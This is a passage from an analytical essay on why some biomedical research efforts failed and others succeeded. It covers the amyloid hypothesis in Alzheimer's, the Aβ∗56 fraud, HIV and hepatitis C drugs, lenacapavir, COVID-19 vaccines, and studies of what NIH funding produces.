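The chemist Derek Lowe has doubted amyloid as a drug target for years on his drug discovery blog. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review* (2025), an essay by an anonymous molecular neuroscientist with no rival theory to promote, makes a detailed case against it. The essay traces the drug failures to a 1995 *Nature* paper by Dora Games and colleagues at Athena Neurosciences, a small Californian company.

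Games's team had engineered the PDAPP mouse, the first to develop plaques much like those in patients. Hardy and Higgins had predicted that, if their hypothesis was right, such a mouse would develop plaques first, then tangles and dying nerve cells, and then memory loss. A commentary in the same issue said the mouse had settled the argument over amyloid, "perhaps for good".

Most of the sequence was missing in the mice. They had plaques with inflammation around them but no tangles, and the nerve cells near the plaques looked stressed rather than dead. The paper included no memory tests. In later tests, memory problems appeared before the plaques did and did not worsen as they do in patients. The mice also carried 40 copies of a mutant human APP gene, while a person normally has two copies of APP. They made at least ten times as much of the protein as the human brain used for comparison, so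 the excess protein may have caused some of the damage.

The drug company Elan bought Athena within a year for $638 million. Elan's vaccine AN1792 worked well in PDAPP mice but failed in people. By 2013, according to the essay, Elan had sponsored four failed Alzheimer's drugs and lost more than $2 billion.

These are good reasons to distrust the mouse as a disease model, but weaker reasons to reject the theory. Ordinary mice do not develop tangles with age, so a mouse with only extra amyloid could hardly show whether amyloid leads to tangles in people. The author also leaves out lecanemab and donanemab, whose modest success suggests that amyloid does some harm.

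In a milder version of this explanation, the theory was incomplete. Bart De Strooper, an Alzheimer's researcher, has argued that a direct progression from amyloid to dementia does not fit what doctors see. In a 2016 abstract, which he quotes in a comment on *The Bad Medicine of Doctored* (2025), he describes a long middle phase in which the brain's support cells and blood vessels react to amyloid, at first compensating for the damage and later making it irreversible. A drug that removed only the amyloid might then do little.

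Another possibility is that drug developers targeted amyloid in the wrong place. Drugs that blocked the enzymes that make amyloid-beta left patients slightly worse off, and most researchers blamed side effects. A scientist at the University of California, Irvine, commenting on Alzforum's *Sylvain Lesné, Who Found Aβ∗56, Accused of Image Manipulation*, thinks the drugs worsened the disease itself, because the harmful amyloid is inside nerve cells.

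Researchers may also have been studying more than one disease. According to APM Reports, a handful of neurologists and officials argued in the 1970s that mental decline in old age was the same illness as the rare Alzheimer's disease of middle age. If they were wrong, the genetics of families with early-onset Alzheimer's would reveal little about most patients.

### The case that the drugs were too weak and too late

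David Schneider-Joseph, an engineer who works on AI safety and spent six months reading the Alzheimer's literature, argues in *In Defense Of The Amyloid Hypothesis* that the theory is right. In this account, amyloid builds up for 15 years or more with few symptoms. Most people have a little abnormal tau in the brain's memory regions by middle age, and enough amyloid makes it spread. The tau then kills nerve cells, and by that stage it keeps spreading even without amyloid.

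This would explain why plaques match symptoms poorly and why some healthy old people have them. Researchers measure amyloid in centiloids, a scale on which a healthy young brain scores about 0 and a typical Alzheimer's patient about 100. The explanation also fits brain scans of people without symptoms, in which every extra 10 centiloids multiplied the probability of finding abnormal tau within five years by 2.7. That is a correlation, but drugs that remove amyloid also lower measures of tau, which suggests that amyloid is at least partly responsible for the abnormal tau.

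Schneider-Joseph also responds to the worry about early-onset families. In both forms of the disease, amyloid first appears in the same brain networks and tau in the same memory regions. The tau also folds into the same shape in both, although tau takes at least seven other shapes in human disease. This is good evidence that the two forms share most of their course, though they could still begin differently and converge on the same tau.

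On this view, most of the failed antibodies did not clear enough plaque, while lecanemab and donanemab cleared it from people who had been ill for about 15 years. Schneider-Joseph thinks a successful treatment needs an antibody that binds the right form of amyloid and a molecular "shuttle" that carries the antibody from the blood into the brain, and that it needs to begin at least ten years before symptoms. No trial has yet combined all three.

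This account risks excusing any failure, because a defender can always say the patients should have started treatment earlier. Schneider-Joseph limits that risk by predicting that, by about 2037, a treatment aimed only at amyloid will slow cognitive decline by at least 75% in a randomised, placebo-controlled trial. The prediction also requires that a result that strong would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring if the drug did nothing. Schneider-Joseph will count the prediction as refuted if a safe drug keeps amyloid very low in people without symptoms but slows decline by far less than 75%.

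### The case that the field was badly run

In 2019 the journalist Sharon Begley interviewed more than two dozen scientists for the medical news site STAT. Many told her that believers in the amyloid hypothesis had controlled grants, journals and conference programmes for decades. Begley found no organised plot and thought the believers were sincere.

Rachael Neve, who helped identify the APP gene in 1987, said an official at an NIH institute told her to collaborate with amyloid researchers or lose her funding. Ruth Itzhaki reported in 1991 that she had found a herpes virus in the brains of people who died with Alzheimer's, but only after nearly half a dozen journals had rejected the paper. When she applied for a grant in 2004, one of four reviewers gave her top marks, but the application failed because of two others, one of whom called infection "a fringe topic".

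Drug companies had their own reasons to follow the majority. An industry scientist told Begley that an executive whose amyloid drug failed could say the best academics had recommended it, an excuse that wasn't available to one who had backed something unusual.

Leading amyloid researchers disagreed about whether this narrow focus slowed progress. Paul Aisen rejected the idea that more openness would have sped it up. Dennis Selkoe thought broader research would have put the field further ahead, but he blamed the narrowness on NIH's small Alzheimer's budget. His budget explanation is plausible, because when a panel can fund only a few proposals, one hostile review is enough to keep an unusual one from being funded.

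How far amyloid crowded out other ideas depends on what one counts.

| What was counted | Share aimed at amyloid |
|---|---|
| All Alzheimer's spending in 2015, as estimated by the founder of a company with a rival drug | 90% |
| Disease-modifying compounds in trials, 2002–2012 (Cummings and colleagues) | 48% |
| NIH dementia funding in 2022, projects that mention amyloid | About 46% |
| Disease-modifying phase 3 trials in 2020 | 35% |
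| Disease-modifying phase 2 trials in 2020 | 20% |

The NIH share is $1.6 billion, a figure from the law school newspaper Obiter Dicta, divided by the 2022 total of $3.5 billion from HHS, the US health department. It is probably too high, because a scientist proposing a rival theory would normally mention amyloid too. Amyloid was clearly the largest single idea, but by 2020 most trials were testing something else. None of these figures covers research grants in the 1990s and early 2000s, the period many of the complaints are about.

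Begley's article described three treatments whose backers had struggled to get support: an antiviral, an anti-inflammatory, and bryostatin, which was meant to restore connections between nerve cells. All three have since missed their main goals in phase 2 trials, bryostatin in 2019 and the others in 2025. At the usual phase 2 success rate of about a third, three unrelated drugs would all fail around 30% of the time, so these failures are only mild evidence against the neglected ideas. Patients in these trials already had symptoms, so the drugs may also have been given too late.

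The infection theory has better support from research on prevention. Wales offered a shingles vaccine to people born on or after 2 September 1933 but not to those born just before. Researchers compared the two groups and estimated in 2025 that vaccination had cut new dementia diagnoses by about a fifth over seven years. Shingles comes from a different herpes virus from the one Itzhaki studied, and the vaccine might work by stimulating the immune system generally. Still, a fifth is a large effect for a cheap vaccine, and it suggests that at least one idea outside the mainstream deserved more attention.

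### How much the fraud mattered

The journalist Charles Piller makes the most serious accusation. In *How Decades Of Research Misconduct Stalled An Alzheimer’s Cure*, an extract from his book *Doctored*, he describes how a whistleblower led him to the work of Sylvain Lesné at the University of Minnesota. In 2006 Lesné, his supervisor Karen Ashe and their colleagues had reported in *Nature* that a cluster of amyloid-beta molecules called Aβ∗56 impaired memory. The finding seemed to explain why plaques matched symptoms poorly, since small, dissolved clusters could be doing the damage instead.

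The whistleblower was Matthew Schrag, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University. He found signs of manipulation in 20 of Lesné's papers, half of them about Aβ∗56. The signs included duplicated bands in images of protein tests. *Science* published Piller's investigation in July 2022, and *Nature* retracted the 2006 paper in 2024. Schrag found nothing suspicious in papers that Ashe's laboratory published without Lesné, and Ashe maintains that Aβ∗56 is real.

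The paper cannot have launched the search for amyloid drugs. Hardy and Higgins published their hypothesis 14 years earlier, AN1792 had already failed, and the first amyloid antibody was in human trials by 2005. Ashe says that no clinical trial has ever targeted the type of amyloid-beta to which Aβ∗56 belongs. Lecanemab's inventors did design it to bind dissolved clusters, but the Uppsala researcher whose laboratory made the original antibody says, in a comment on the Alzforum article, that the idea came from an inherited APP mutation his group described in 2001.

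The main evidence for amyloid is genetic, and it came from many independent laboratories. Without any of the papers on Aβ∗56, the evidence from early-onset families, people with Down syndrome and the Icelandic mutation would still point to amyloid.

NIH's whole dementia budget grew more than fivefold between 2015 and 2022, so its spending on amyloid would have risen sharply even without Lesné's paper. GEN, a biotechnology news site, however, treats the growth of NIH's amyloid funding to $1.6 billion a year as a sign of the paper's influence.

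The fraud did waste other scientists' time. A group at the Uniformed Services University tried for about a year to detect Aβ∗56 and gave up. A researcher in Düsseldorf complained that journal reviewers had repeatedly asked authors to show it in their samples. In another comment on *The Bad Medicine of Doctored*, an amyloid geneticist who has consulted for Eisai, Lilly and Roche estimates that the fraud wasted several million dollars and some time in several laboratories. The geneticist has an interest in a low estimate, but nobody has supported a higher one with evidence.

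How long the error lasted is more worrying. Many laboratories failed to find Aβ∗56, but most never published their results. Researchers who heard about these failures at conferences knew to be sceptical, while others had only the *Nature* paper, which had been cited about 2,300 times.

According to the same geneticist, Lesné's case is the only one in Piller's book that concerns amyloid. Other misconduct may have done more direct harm. Schrag had first been investigating simufilam, a drug that acts on a protein in the cell's internal skeleton. Despite allegations of doctored images in the research behind simufilam, its maker tested it against a placebo in two phase 3 trials with about 1,900 people, and it did not help. In 2024 NIH found that Eliezer Masliah, who had run the neuroscience division of its National Institute on Aging since 2016, had committed misconduct in two papers. Much of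 Masliah's work was on Parkinson's disease, but his division also funded Alzheimer's research.

### Predictions and results

The explanations predict different results for drugs that clear plaque, drugs that lower tau and treatment before symptoms.

| Explanation | Clearing plaque after symptoms | Lowering tau after symptoms | Clearing plaque before symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amyloid is the wrong target | No benefit | May work | No benefit |
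| Amyloid is one cause among several | Small benefit | Small benefit | Moderate benefit |
| Drugs were too weak and too late | Small benefit | Probably a larger benefit | Large benefit |
| The field was badly run | No clear prediction | Neglected targets do well once funded | No clear prediction |
| Results so far | Decline 27–29% slower | Unclear; at the best dose, 26% slower at 76 weeks and 38% at 96 weeks | No fair test yet |

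The antibody trials are strong evidence against the idea that amyloid is irrelevant, partly because results tended to be better when a drug removed more plaque. Solanezumab removed almost none and had little or no effect on decline. In its main phase 3 trials, gantenerumab fully cleared plaque in only about a quarter of patients. Patients on the drug declined 6–8% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison is rough because the trials enrolled different patients, but the pattern is hard to explain if plaque is harmless.

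The evidence that earlier treatment works better is less clear than supporters suggest. In its trial, donanemab slowed decline by 36% among people with low or medium tau and by 29% among all participants. But it reduced decline by about 0.7 points in both groups. The percentage was higher in the first group because people with less tau decline more slowly even without treatment.

PharmTech (2025) reported that over three years, participants who took donanemab from the start were 27% less likely to progress than those who switched to it from placebo after 18 months. This shows that patients do worse when treatment is delayed, but not that the drug works better when given earlier, because late starters would also do worse on a drug that was equally effective at every stage.

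Tau drugs should be a good test of Schneider-Joseph's account. If tau is what kills nerve cells, lowering it should help people with symptoms more than clearing amyloid does. Schneider-Joseph was optimistic about diranersen, then called BIIB080, before its phase 2 results came out. The drug lowered tau substantially, but its benefit at 76 weeks was no clearer than that of the amyloid antibodies, and the larger benefit reported at 96 weeks came after the placebo-controlled part of the trial had ended. This is weak evidence against the account, and a larger trial could reverse it.

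Guth (2026) reviewed 567 trials and found negative results for every type of target, including tau, inflammation and metabolism. Guth blames the way researchers define the disease, the timing of treatment and the choice of endpoints, and thinks institutional and financial pressures kept the field from facing these problems. If the choice of amyloid had been the main mistake, the other targets should have done better. Late treatment explains their failure more naturally, though they could also have failed because the disease has so many causes that no single drug can do much.

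Weak drugs and late treatment are probably the best explanation for the failures up to 2018. The evidence does not yet show whether amyloid is the main cause of Alzheimer's or one of several. The donanemab prevention trial should help most with that question.

### What more money could have changed

Modest sums could have fixed some of the mistakes. In the bapineuzumab trials, about a third of the participants without APOE4 who had an amyloid scan had no significant plaque, so the drug had nothing to remove. Scanning everyone would have been expensive, but much cheaper than running a large trial on the wrong patients. Small grants could also have paid to replicate the Aβ∗56 work and to test rival ideas earlier. The antiviral trial had only 120 participants, but it began 26 years after Itzhaki's first paper. The drug failed, so an earlier trial would not have produced a treatment, but researchers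 would have learned that sooner.

Money may have made other mistakes worse. Companies could afford to put solanezumab through three phase 3 trials even though it removed little or no plaque. A poorer industry might have insisted on a drug that cleared plaque before enrolling thousands of people. Elan also paid $638 million for Athena, which gave it a financial reason to trust results from Athena's mouse model. But these are guesses about incentives, and a poorer industry might instead have abandoned Alzheimer's, as several large companies did after their own drugs failed.

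Larger public budgets seem to have broadened the field. The Alzheimer's Association (2026) says NIH and other funders now support many more projects on targets other than amyloid. The association lobbies for this funding, but the 2020 trial counts are consistent with its claim. If Selkoe is right that a shortage of money narrowed the field, the same increase twenty years earlier might have produced useful alternatives by now.

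Other delays would have been hard to shorten with more money. To properly test removing plaque before symptoms appear, scientists first needed a way to see it in living people, which they did not have until the early 2000s, and then an antibody that removed it. Blood tests now make it easier to find people with amyloid. Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026) reports that a test from Roche and Lilly can identify amyloid in patients with cognitive problems.

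The donanemab prevention trial began in August 2021 and will take more than six years. Doubling the number of participants would roughly halve the time needed to see a given number of people fall ill. But if the drug works by preventing damage that builds up over a decade, a trial that ended after three years could miss most of the benefit, however many people took part.

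## Biomedical problems that did yield, and what set them apart

People cite cancer, HIV vaccines and Alzheimer's drugs as warnings because those efforts went badly. But a list of only failures or only successes can't show what research effort usually achieves. Comparing two attempts on the same disease is more useful. Researchers have tried to develop both drugs and vaccines against HIV and hepatitis C. The drugs worked against both viruses, but there is still no vaccine for either.

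### HIV drugs, 1987 to 1996

In 1964 Jerome Horwitz, a chemist with a grant from the National Cancer Institute, made a compound meant to stop cancer cells from copying their DNA. It failed against leukaemia in mice. Twenty years later, scientists at the institute and at the drug company Burroughs Wellcome found that the same compound, zidovudine (AZT), stopped HIV from multiplying in cell cultures. Zidovudine resembles one of the building blocks of DNA. When HIV's copying enzyme, reverse transcriptase, adds it to a growing DNA chain by mistake, the chain stops growing.

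The first randomised trial of zidovudine, in 1986, enrolled 282 people with AIDS or severe symptoms leading up to it. Within about six months, 19 people on placebo had died, compared with one on the drug, and the investigators stopped the trial early. The FDA approved zidovudine in March 1987, less than three years after Heckler's announcement.

The benefit did not last. In the Concorde trial, 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms started zidovudine either immediately or only when they became ill. After three years, about the same number had died in each group. A historian writing in 1993, when the results came out, could reasonably have listed HIV drugs among the expensive disappointments.

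Resistance was the main problem, because HIV mutates so fast that a virus able to survive zidovudine soon appears. As with childhood leukaemia, the answer was to combine drugs. If HIV needs a different mutation to survive each of three drugs, the expected number of new viruses with all three mutations is

$$10^{7} \times (10^{-5})^{3} = 10^{-8} \text{ per day}$$

or one in about 270,000 years. The real margin is much smaller, partly because patients who miss doses let the virus become resistant one step at a time. Still, three drugs together can work when the same three, taken one after another, would fail.

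Combination therapy for HIV became standard in 1996, after companies developed protease inhibitors. These drugs block an enzyme that HIV uses to cut its proteins to size. Understanding the mechanism helped, since chemists used the enzyme's three-dimensional structure to design the drugs. Doctors could also now measure the amount of virus in a patient's blood and see within weeks whether a combination was working. This measurement proved an excellent surrogate endpoint, unlike the antibody levels that misled HIV vaccine developers. In a 1997 trial of 1,156 patients, adding a protease inhibitor to two older drugs cut the share who developed AIDS or died from 11% to 6%. The age-adjusted US death rate from HIV fell by 47% between 1996 and 1997. Today 32.1 million people worldwide take HIV drugs, according to UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026).

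Yaqub (2015) points out in *Explaining Variation in Medical Innovation* that drugs were also easier to test than vaccines. Early HIV drugs were highly toxic, but desperately ill patients with few alternatives were willing to take them, so doctors could improve the drugs through use. Vaccines are given to healthy people, who would not accept similar side effects.

### Preventing HIV without a vaccine

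HIV drugs can also protect people who do not have the virus. The FDA approved the first daily pill for this purpose in 2012. The pill works well when people take it, but many do not take it every day. Lenacapavir, made by the US company Gilead, avoids this problem because one injection lasts six months. It acts on the capsid, the protein shell around the virus's genes. Gilead also started with patients who had few alternatives. The FDA first approved the drug in 2022, for people whose HIV resisted many other drugs, according to POZ, an HIV magazine.

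Bekker, Das and colleagues reported the PURPOSE 1 trial in *Twice-Yearly Lenacapavir or Daily F/TAF for HIV Prevention in Cisgender Women*. The trial assigned 5,338 girls and young women in South Africa and Uganda to lenacapavir injections or one of two daily pills. To keep the trial double-blind, every participant got both injections and pills, one of which was a placebo. None of the 2,134 participants assigned to lenacapavir became infected with HIV, compared with 55 of the 3,204 assigned to the pills. If the injection had been only as good as the pills, about 37 participants in the lenacapavir group would have become infected.

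Because giving any group only a placebo would have been unethical, the investigators estimated how often similar women caught HIV by testing everyone who came forward for screening and working out which infections were recent. The infection rate on lenacapavir was far below this background rate, but the rate on the pills was not clearly below it, mainly because most participants seldom took them. In PURPOSE 2, a trial among gay and bisexual men and transgender people, lenacapavir cut the risk of infection by 96% compared with the background rate.

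The FDA approved lenacapavir for HIV prevention on 18 June 2025. The drug took nearly 20 years to develop, according to Gilead's *Yeztugo® (Lenacapavir) Is Now the First and Only FDA-Approved HIV Prevention Option* (2025). Zambia and Eswatini began offering it that December. By April 2026 eight African countries had started more than 11,000 people on it, according to the Clinton Health Access Initiative (2026), and by October nine countries had reached 175,000. The United States and the Global Fund, which finances much of the HIV treatment in poorer countries, aim to reach three million people by the end of 2028. Supply has been one obstacle, and Eswatini had to set aside 10,000 doses for people due a second injection, according to aidsmap's *Nearly 200,000 lenacapavir shots given across Africa, but supply issues pose challenges* (2026). Price should be less of a problem from 2027, when UNAIDS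 expects generic versions to cost $40 a year in eligible countries, compared with a US list price of $28,218. The first generic doses reached Zambia in November 2026, according to The Global Fund's *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026).

HIV prevention therefore counts as a failure if the goal was a vaccine, but not if the goal was a highly effective way to prevent infection. Researchers reached that second goal in 2025, by a route that hardly anyone had in mind in 1984. Lenacapavir is not a full substitute for a vaccine, because people need an injection every six months for as long as they are at risk, and someone has to keep paying for it.

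### The hepatitis C cure

Hepatitis C slowly damages the liver and can lead to cirrhosis or cancer. Scientists at the biotechnology company Chiron identified the virus in 1989, but for the next ten years nobody could grow it reliably in the laboratory. The standard treatment became interferon, which stimulates the immune system, combined with an older antiviral drug. It took up to a year, made many patients miserable and cured only about half of those with the most common type.

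In 1999 Volker Lohmann, Ralf Bartenschlager and colleagues in Mainz, Germany, got around the problem by growing only part of the virus. They removed the genes for its outer parts and kept those for the machinery that copies it. They then added a gene that protects cells from an antibiotic and put the resulting RNA into human liver cancer cells. When they added the antibiotic, only cells in which the RNA was copying itself survived. The surviving colonies contained a "replicon", which multiplied like the virus but could not infect anyone.

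Drug companies could now add a compound to the cells and see within days whether it slowed the copying. Bristol Myers Squibb screened about a million compounds this way and eventually developed daclatasvir. Its scientists found the drug's target only afterwards, by growing resistant replicons and checking which gene had changed. The target was a protein called NS5A, whose role in copying the virus was unclear. In the first human trial, published in 2010, a single 100 mg dose cut the amount of virus in the blood about 2,000-fold within a day.

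The FDA approved sofosbuvir, which blocks the enzyme hepatitis C uses to copy itself, in December 2013. Less than a year later it approved a pill combining sofosbuvir with a drug that targets the viral protein NS5A, which cured more than nine in ten patients in about 12 weeks. Doctors consider patients cured if no virus is detectable 12 weeks after treatment ends, and relapses after that are rare. A cure is possible because hepatitis C, unlike HIV, does not insert a copy of its genes into the patient's DNA.

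It took about 25 years to get from identifying the hepatitis C virus to a cure, and for the first ten nobody had a good disease model. That model, the replicon, came from a university laboratory and did not depend on a crash programme, although companies then spent heavily on drugs it helped them find. There is still no hepatitis C vaccine. The most advanced candidate did not prevent lasting infection in a trial of 548 people who inject drugs, published in 2021.

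### COVID-19 vaccines and their debt to HIV research

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and British hospitals began vaccinating people on 8 December. The virus was a far easier target than HIV. Most people who catch COVID-19 clear the virus and are then protected for at least some time, so a vaccine could imitate natural immunity. The virus also mutates much more slowly than HIV and does not insert itself into human DNA.

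It was also easy to test a vaccine while the disease was spreading fast. Pfizer and BioNTech's trial had about 43,000 participants, split almost equally between vaccine and placebo. It recorded 170 cases in less than four months, eight of them in the vaccine group, so efficacy was

$$1 - \frac{8}{162} \approx 95\%$$

RV144, the HIV vaccine trial in Thailand, needed about three years of follow-up to record 125 infections.

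Money clearly helped speed up COVID-19 vaccine development. Harris (2021), in *The Repeated Setbacks of HIV Vaccine Development Laid the Groundwork for SARS-CoV-2*, puts public spending on COVID-19 vaccine research at $18–23 billion in the first 15 months, more than the world has spent on HIV vaccine research since 2000. Governments also committed at least $70 billion to advance purchases. Because governments carried much of the risk, companies could overlap the stages of testing and start manufacturing before they had results. This is good evidence that money can save years once a workable method exists, but it would have bought far less without one. Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, points out that researchers had spent decades studying messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making a protein.

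Harris argues that many of these methods came from failed HIV vaccines. Of 143 COVID-19 vaccines that had reached human trials by February 2022, he traces 119, or 83%, to approaches that researchers had tried against HIV. The 119 include 47 made from purified viral protein (like those in the VAX trials), 40 made from DNA or RNA, and 23 that use a harmless virus to carry genes (as in STEP). Harris considers the objection that vaccines against Ebola and earlier coronaviruses deserve the credit. He replies that those projects drew on the same knowledge, and that the first Ebola vaccine to protect monkeys used Ad5, the same cold virus as STEP.

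The 83% figure probably overstates the debt, because it shows that two vaccines used the same general method, not that the second depended on the first. The hepatitis B vaccine, for example, was already a purified viral protein in the 1980s, more than a decade before the VAX trials. Other links are more direct. When President Clinton called for an AIDS vaccine in 1997, he also announced a new vaccine research centre at NIH. Scientists there later helped find how to hold a coronavirus spike in the shape it has before infection, and both the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines use that design. Drew Weissman, who with Katalin Karikó found how to stop injected messenger RNA from provoking a harmful immune reaction, had been trying to make an HIV vaccine.

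Like the search for cancer viruses, the HIV vaccine effort produced considerable value beyond its original goal. That matters little to a funder who cares only about the goal, but it should count in judging whether the money was wasted.

### Why some diseases have vaccines and others do not

Yaqub, who studies innovation at the University of Sussex, wanted to know what makes a vaccine "difficult" to develop. He began with HIV because its vaccine research was well funded, so neglect could not explain the failure. He concluded from scientific reviews, histories and researchers' accounts that developers faced two obstacles. They could not safely test their most promising types of vaccine in people, and they had no animal model that reliably predicted results in people.

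Yaqub then checked whether the same two obstacles could explain the record for 33 other diseases. He chose them at random from a British government list of dangerous microbes, while making sure that every combination of the two obstacles was represented. He counted a disease as safe to study in people if its symptoms normally clear up with or without routine treatment. He counted an animal model as usable if the animal's disease resembled the human one. The table shows how he sorted the 34 diseases and how many have a licensed vaccine today.

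| | Usable animal model | No usable animal model |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe to test in people** | Influenza, tetanus, cholera, typhoid, group A strep (4 of 5) | Measles, mumps, rubella, adenovirus, chickenpox, whooping cough (6 of 6) |
| **Dangerous to test in people** | Polio, hepatitis A, hepatitis B, meningitis, diphtheria, yellow fever, anthrax, rabies, HPV, rotavirus, Ebola, chlamydia, syphilis (11 of 13) | HIV, tuberculosis, malaria, dengue, gonorrhoea, hepatitis C, Epstein–Barr, herpes simplex, shigella, cytomegalovirus (3 of 10) |

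Vaccines exist for 21 of the 24 diseases with at least one of the two ways of testing, but for only three of the ten with neither. The vaccines for those three (tuberculosis, malaria and dengue) all have serious limitations. The three diseases without a vaccine among the 24 are group A strep, chlamydia and syphilis, which antibiotics can treat, so there was less demand for one. If the two obstacles made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in 500.

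The main weakness is that Yaqub sorted the diseases himself, already knowing which had vaccines. He avoided the official risk ratings because they partly depend on whether a vaccine exists, but the same problem could have affected his own judgements, because an animal model looks better once it has led to a vaccine. Some of his choices are also debatable. He classes tetanus and measles as safe, although tetanus often kills even with treatment, and measles was killing more than 2.6 million people a year in the early 1960s, according to the figures Pielke cites.

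A rival explanation is that the immune system can usually beat a disease that normally clears up, which would make a vaccine easier to design even if testing were no easier. Most of the diseases in the bottom right of the table either persist in the body for years or can infect the same person again. But natural immunity does not explain every success. People who survive tetanus are not immune to it, and HPV infection protects poorly against reinfection, yet the vaccines for both work extremely well.

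Some diseases changed category, which lets us compare cases where the biology stayed the same. Yaqub says diphtheria, polio and yellow fever were all once in the difficult group, and that vaccines followed after researchers developed better animal models. Monkeys do not normally catch polio, but researchers found that injecting the virus into their brains paralysed them, which gave a visible result to test vaccines against. Other things also changed in those years. In 1949, researchers discovered that poliovirus would grow in ordinary tissue cultures, though this was also an improvement in testing, like the hepatitis C replicon.

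This suggests funding better disease models before funding more candidates. Yaqub also recommends considering other ways to control a disease when its vaccine is hard to test, and lenacapavir has since shown how well that can work for HIV. The comparison cannot show how much money matters, because it has no spending figures for most of the 34 diseases.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

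Some of the most successful treatments in history came long before anyone could explain them. In May 1796 Edward Jenner, an English country doctor, infected an eight-year-old boy with cowpox, a mild disease that local people believed protected them from smallpox. Nobody would discover a virus for another century. But doctors already gave people smallpox on purpose, through a scratch in the skin, because the illness was usually milder than one caught naturally. Jenner did this to the boy a few weeks later, and he didn't develop the sores and fever that would normally appear within two weeks in someone without protection. Other doctors soon repeated the test on many more people. Smallpox was gone from the world by 1980.

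The Australian psychiatrist John Cade discovered in 1949 that lithium could treat mania, though his reasoning was largely mistaken. He suspected that a toxic substance in patients' urine caused the illness, and he injected guinea pigs with a lithium salt because it dissolved easily. The animals became calm, possibly because the lithium was poisoning them. Cade then gave lithium to ten patients with mania, who improved, some within days. Later placebo-controlled trials confirmed the effect, but scientists still disagree about how it works.

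Jenner and Cade didn't need to know why their methods worked because they had a cheap, fairly reliable test in people that quickly produced clear results. Experience with patients is not enough by itself. Doctors bled their patients for about two thousand years, and many patients recovered, but without a comparison group nobody could see that they would have recovered anyway.

Test speed matters a great deal when researchers have to guess. If each idea has a 1% chance of working, they would need to try 69 to have an even chance of at least one success, because $0.99^{69} \approx 0.5$. If each test takes two weeks, they can finish in under three years. If each takes four years, they will need 276 years, or about 28 if someone pays for ten tests at a time. Good theories help mainly by raising that 1%, which matters most when tests are slow.

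| Treatment | What shows whether it works | How long one test takes |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox vaccine | Reaction to deliberate exposure | About two weeks |
| Lithium | Behaviour of patients with mania | Days to weeks |
| Hepatitis C drugs | Virus in the blood | A day for the first sign, about six months for a cure |
| HIV drug combinations | Virus in the blood | Weeks |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Cases of disease | Under four months |
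| Alzheimer's antibodies | Decline in memory and daily functioning | About 18 months |
| HIV vaccines | New infections among thousands of people | Usually two to six years |

The successes in the table all had quicker tests than the problems that resisted. Quick tests let researchers discard bad ideas faster, but they are not sufficient, because researchers still need a good idea to test. Most patients with advanced pancreatic cancer die within about a year, so a drug trial can show fairly soon whether a treatment prolongs life. The US death rate from the disease is nevertheless slightly higher than it was in 1971.

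## Statistical studies of what more money and more researchers buy

Because economists can't rerun the War on Cancer with a smaller budget, they look for smaller cases in which funding rose or fell by luck. NIH grants provide thousands of these cases. Reviewers score every application, and each institute funds applications in order of score until its money runs out, so the last project funded is barely better than the first one rejected.

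### What an extra $10 million produces

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2018) used this cut-off in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*. They divided NIH research into 14,085 areas, each a combination of a disease, a scientific approach and a year, and looked at the 25 applications on either side of each institute's cut-off. An area with four applications in that band would win two grants on average, so a third grant would be a windfall. They then checked whether areas with windfalls led to more patents for drug and biotechnology companies.

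Azoulay and colleagues found that an extra $10 million in NIH funding led to about 2.7 more company patents, with no sign that public money displaced the companies' own research. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 5.4. It also changed between drafts, from 3.1 in NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015) to 2.3 and finally 2.7.

Few patents lead to a medicine. The estimate was about 0.007 approved drugs per $10 million, or one for every $1.5 billion, but this is little more than a guess because the data included only 332 drugs.

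More than half of the extra patents concerned diseases other than the one NIH was paying to study. The search for cancer viruses and the HIV vaccine effort also produced much of their value outside their original goals. These spillovers help a funder who wants better medicine in general, but a funder who wants one particular problem solved gets less than half of the measured benefit.

Windfalls are also small and unexpected, and they go to projects that scientists have already proposed, so they can't show what happens when a government doubles a field's budget. *Bread Upon the Waters* (2025) comes closer to answering that question. It estimates that doubling the public research that builds on a company's scientific papers raises the company's chance of later patenting from about 30% to 37%.

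### Falling returns in cancer and heart disease

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much health each unit of medical research produced over several decades. Their measure of output, the years of life saved when a disease becomes less deadly, is a product of three numbers:

$$\text{share of deaths from the disease} \times \text{years lost per death} \times \text{percentage fall in its death rate}$$

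If cancer causes a quarter of deaths, the people who die of it lose 30 years of life each, and its death rate falls by 1.2%, the gain is $0.25 \times 30 \times 0.012 = 0.09$ years per person, or 90 years per 1,000 people. They measured the amount of research by counting papers on the disease in PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and divided the years of life saved by that count to get productivity. They then repeated the calculation with only papers on clinical trials.

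| Disease and period | Growth in all papers | Fall in productivity | Growth in trial papers | Fall in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 14.1-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | 16.3-fold | 22.6-fold |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | 24.2-fold | 25.3-fold |

People who quote this study usually cite its trial figures, which show that the years of life saved per 100,000 people by each cancer trial paper fell from more than eight to just over one between 1985 and 2006. But the decline for cancer as a whole almost disappears if all papers, not just trial papers, count as research. The size of the decline also depends on the starting year, because productivity rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s.

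Total progress can speed up even as productivity falls. For all cancers, research grew 3.5-fold while productivity fell 1.2-fold, so the yearly gain was nearly three times as large at the end as at the start ($3.5 / 1.2 \approx 2.9$). In heart disease, the number of papers grew fivefold while the yearly gain stayed about the same. Neither comparison shows what would have happened with less research. Progress against heart disease might have continued at the same rate, or it might have stopped as the easy discoveries ran out.

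The cancer figures have a further problem, because Bloom and colleagues calculated death rates from five-year survival. Earlier diagnosis can inflate that measure, and it leaves out people who never got cancer because they didn't smoke. The number of papers is also a doubtful measure of effort, since scientists may publish more per dollar than they used to. The data end in 2006, before the drugs that cut melanoma deaths, so the figures omit that benefit of research from the 1990s and 2000s.

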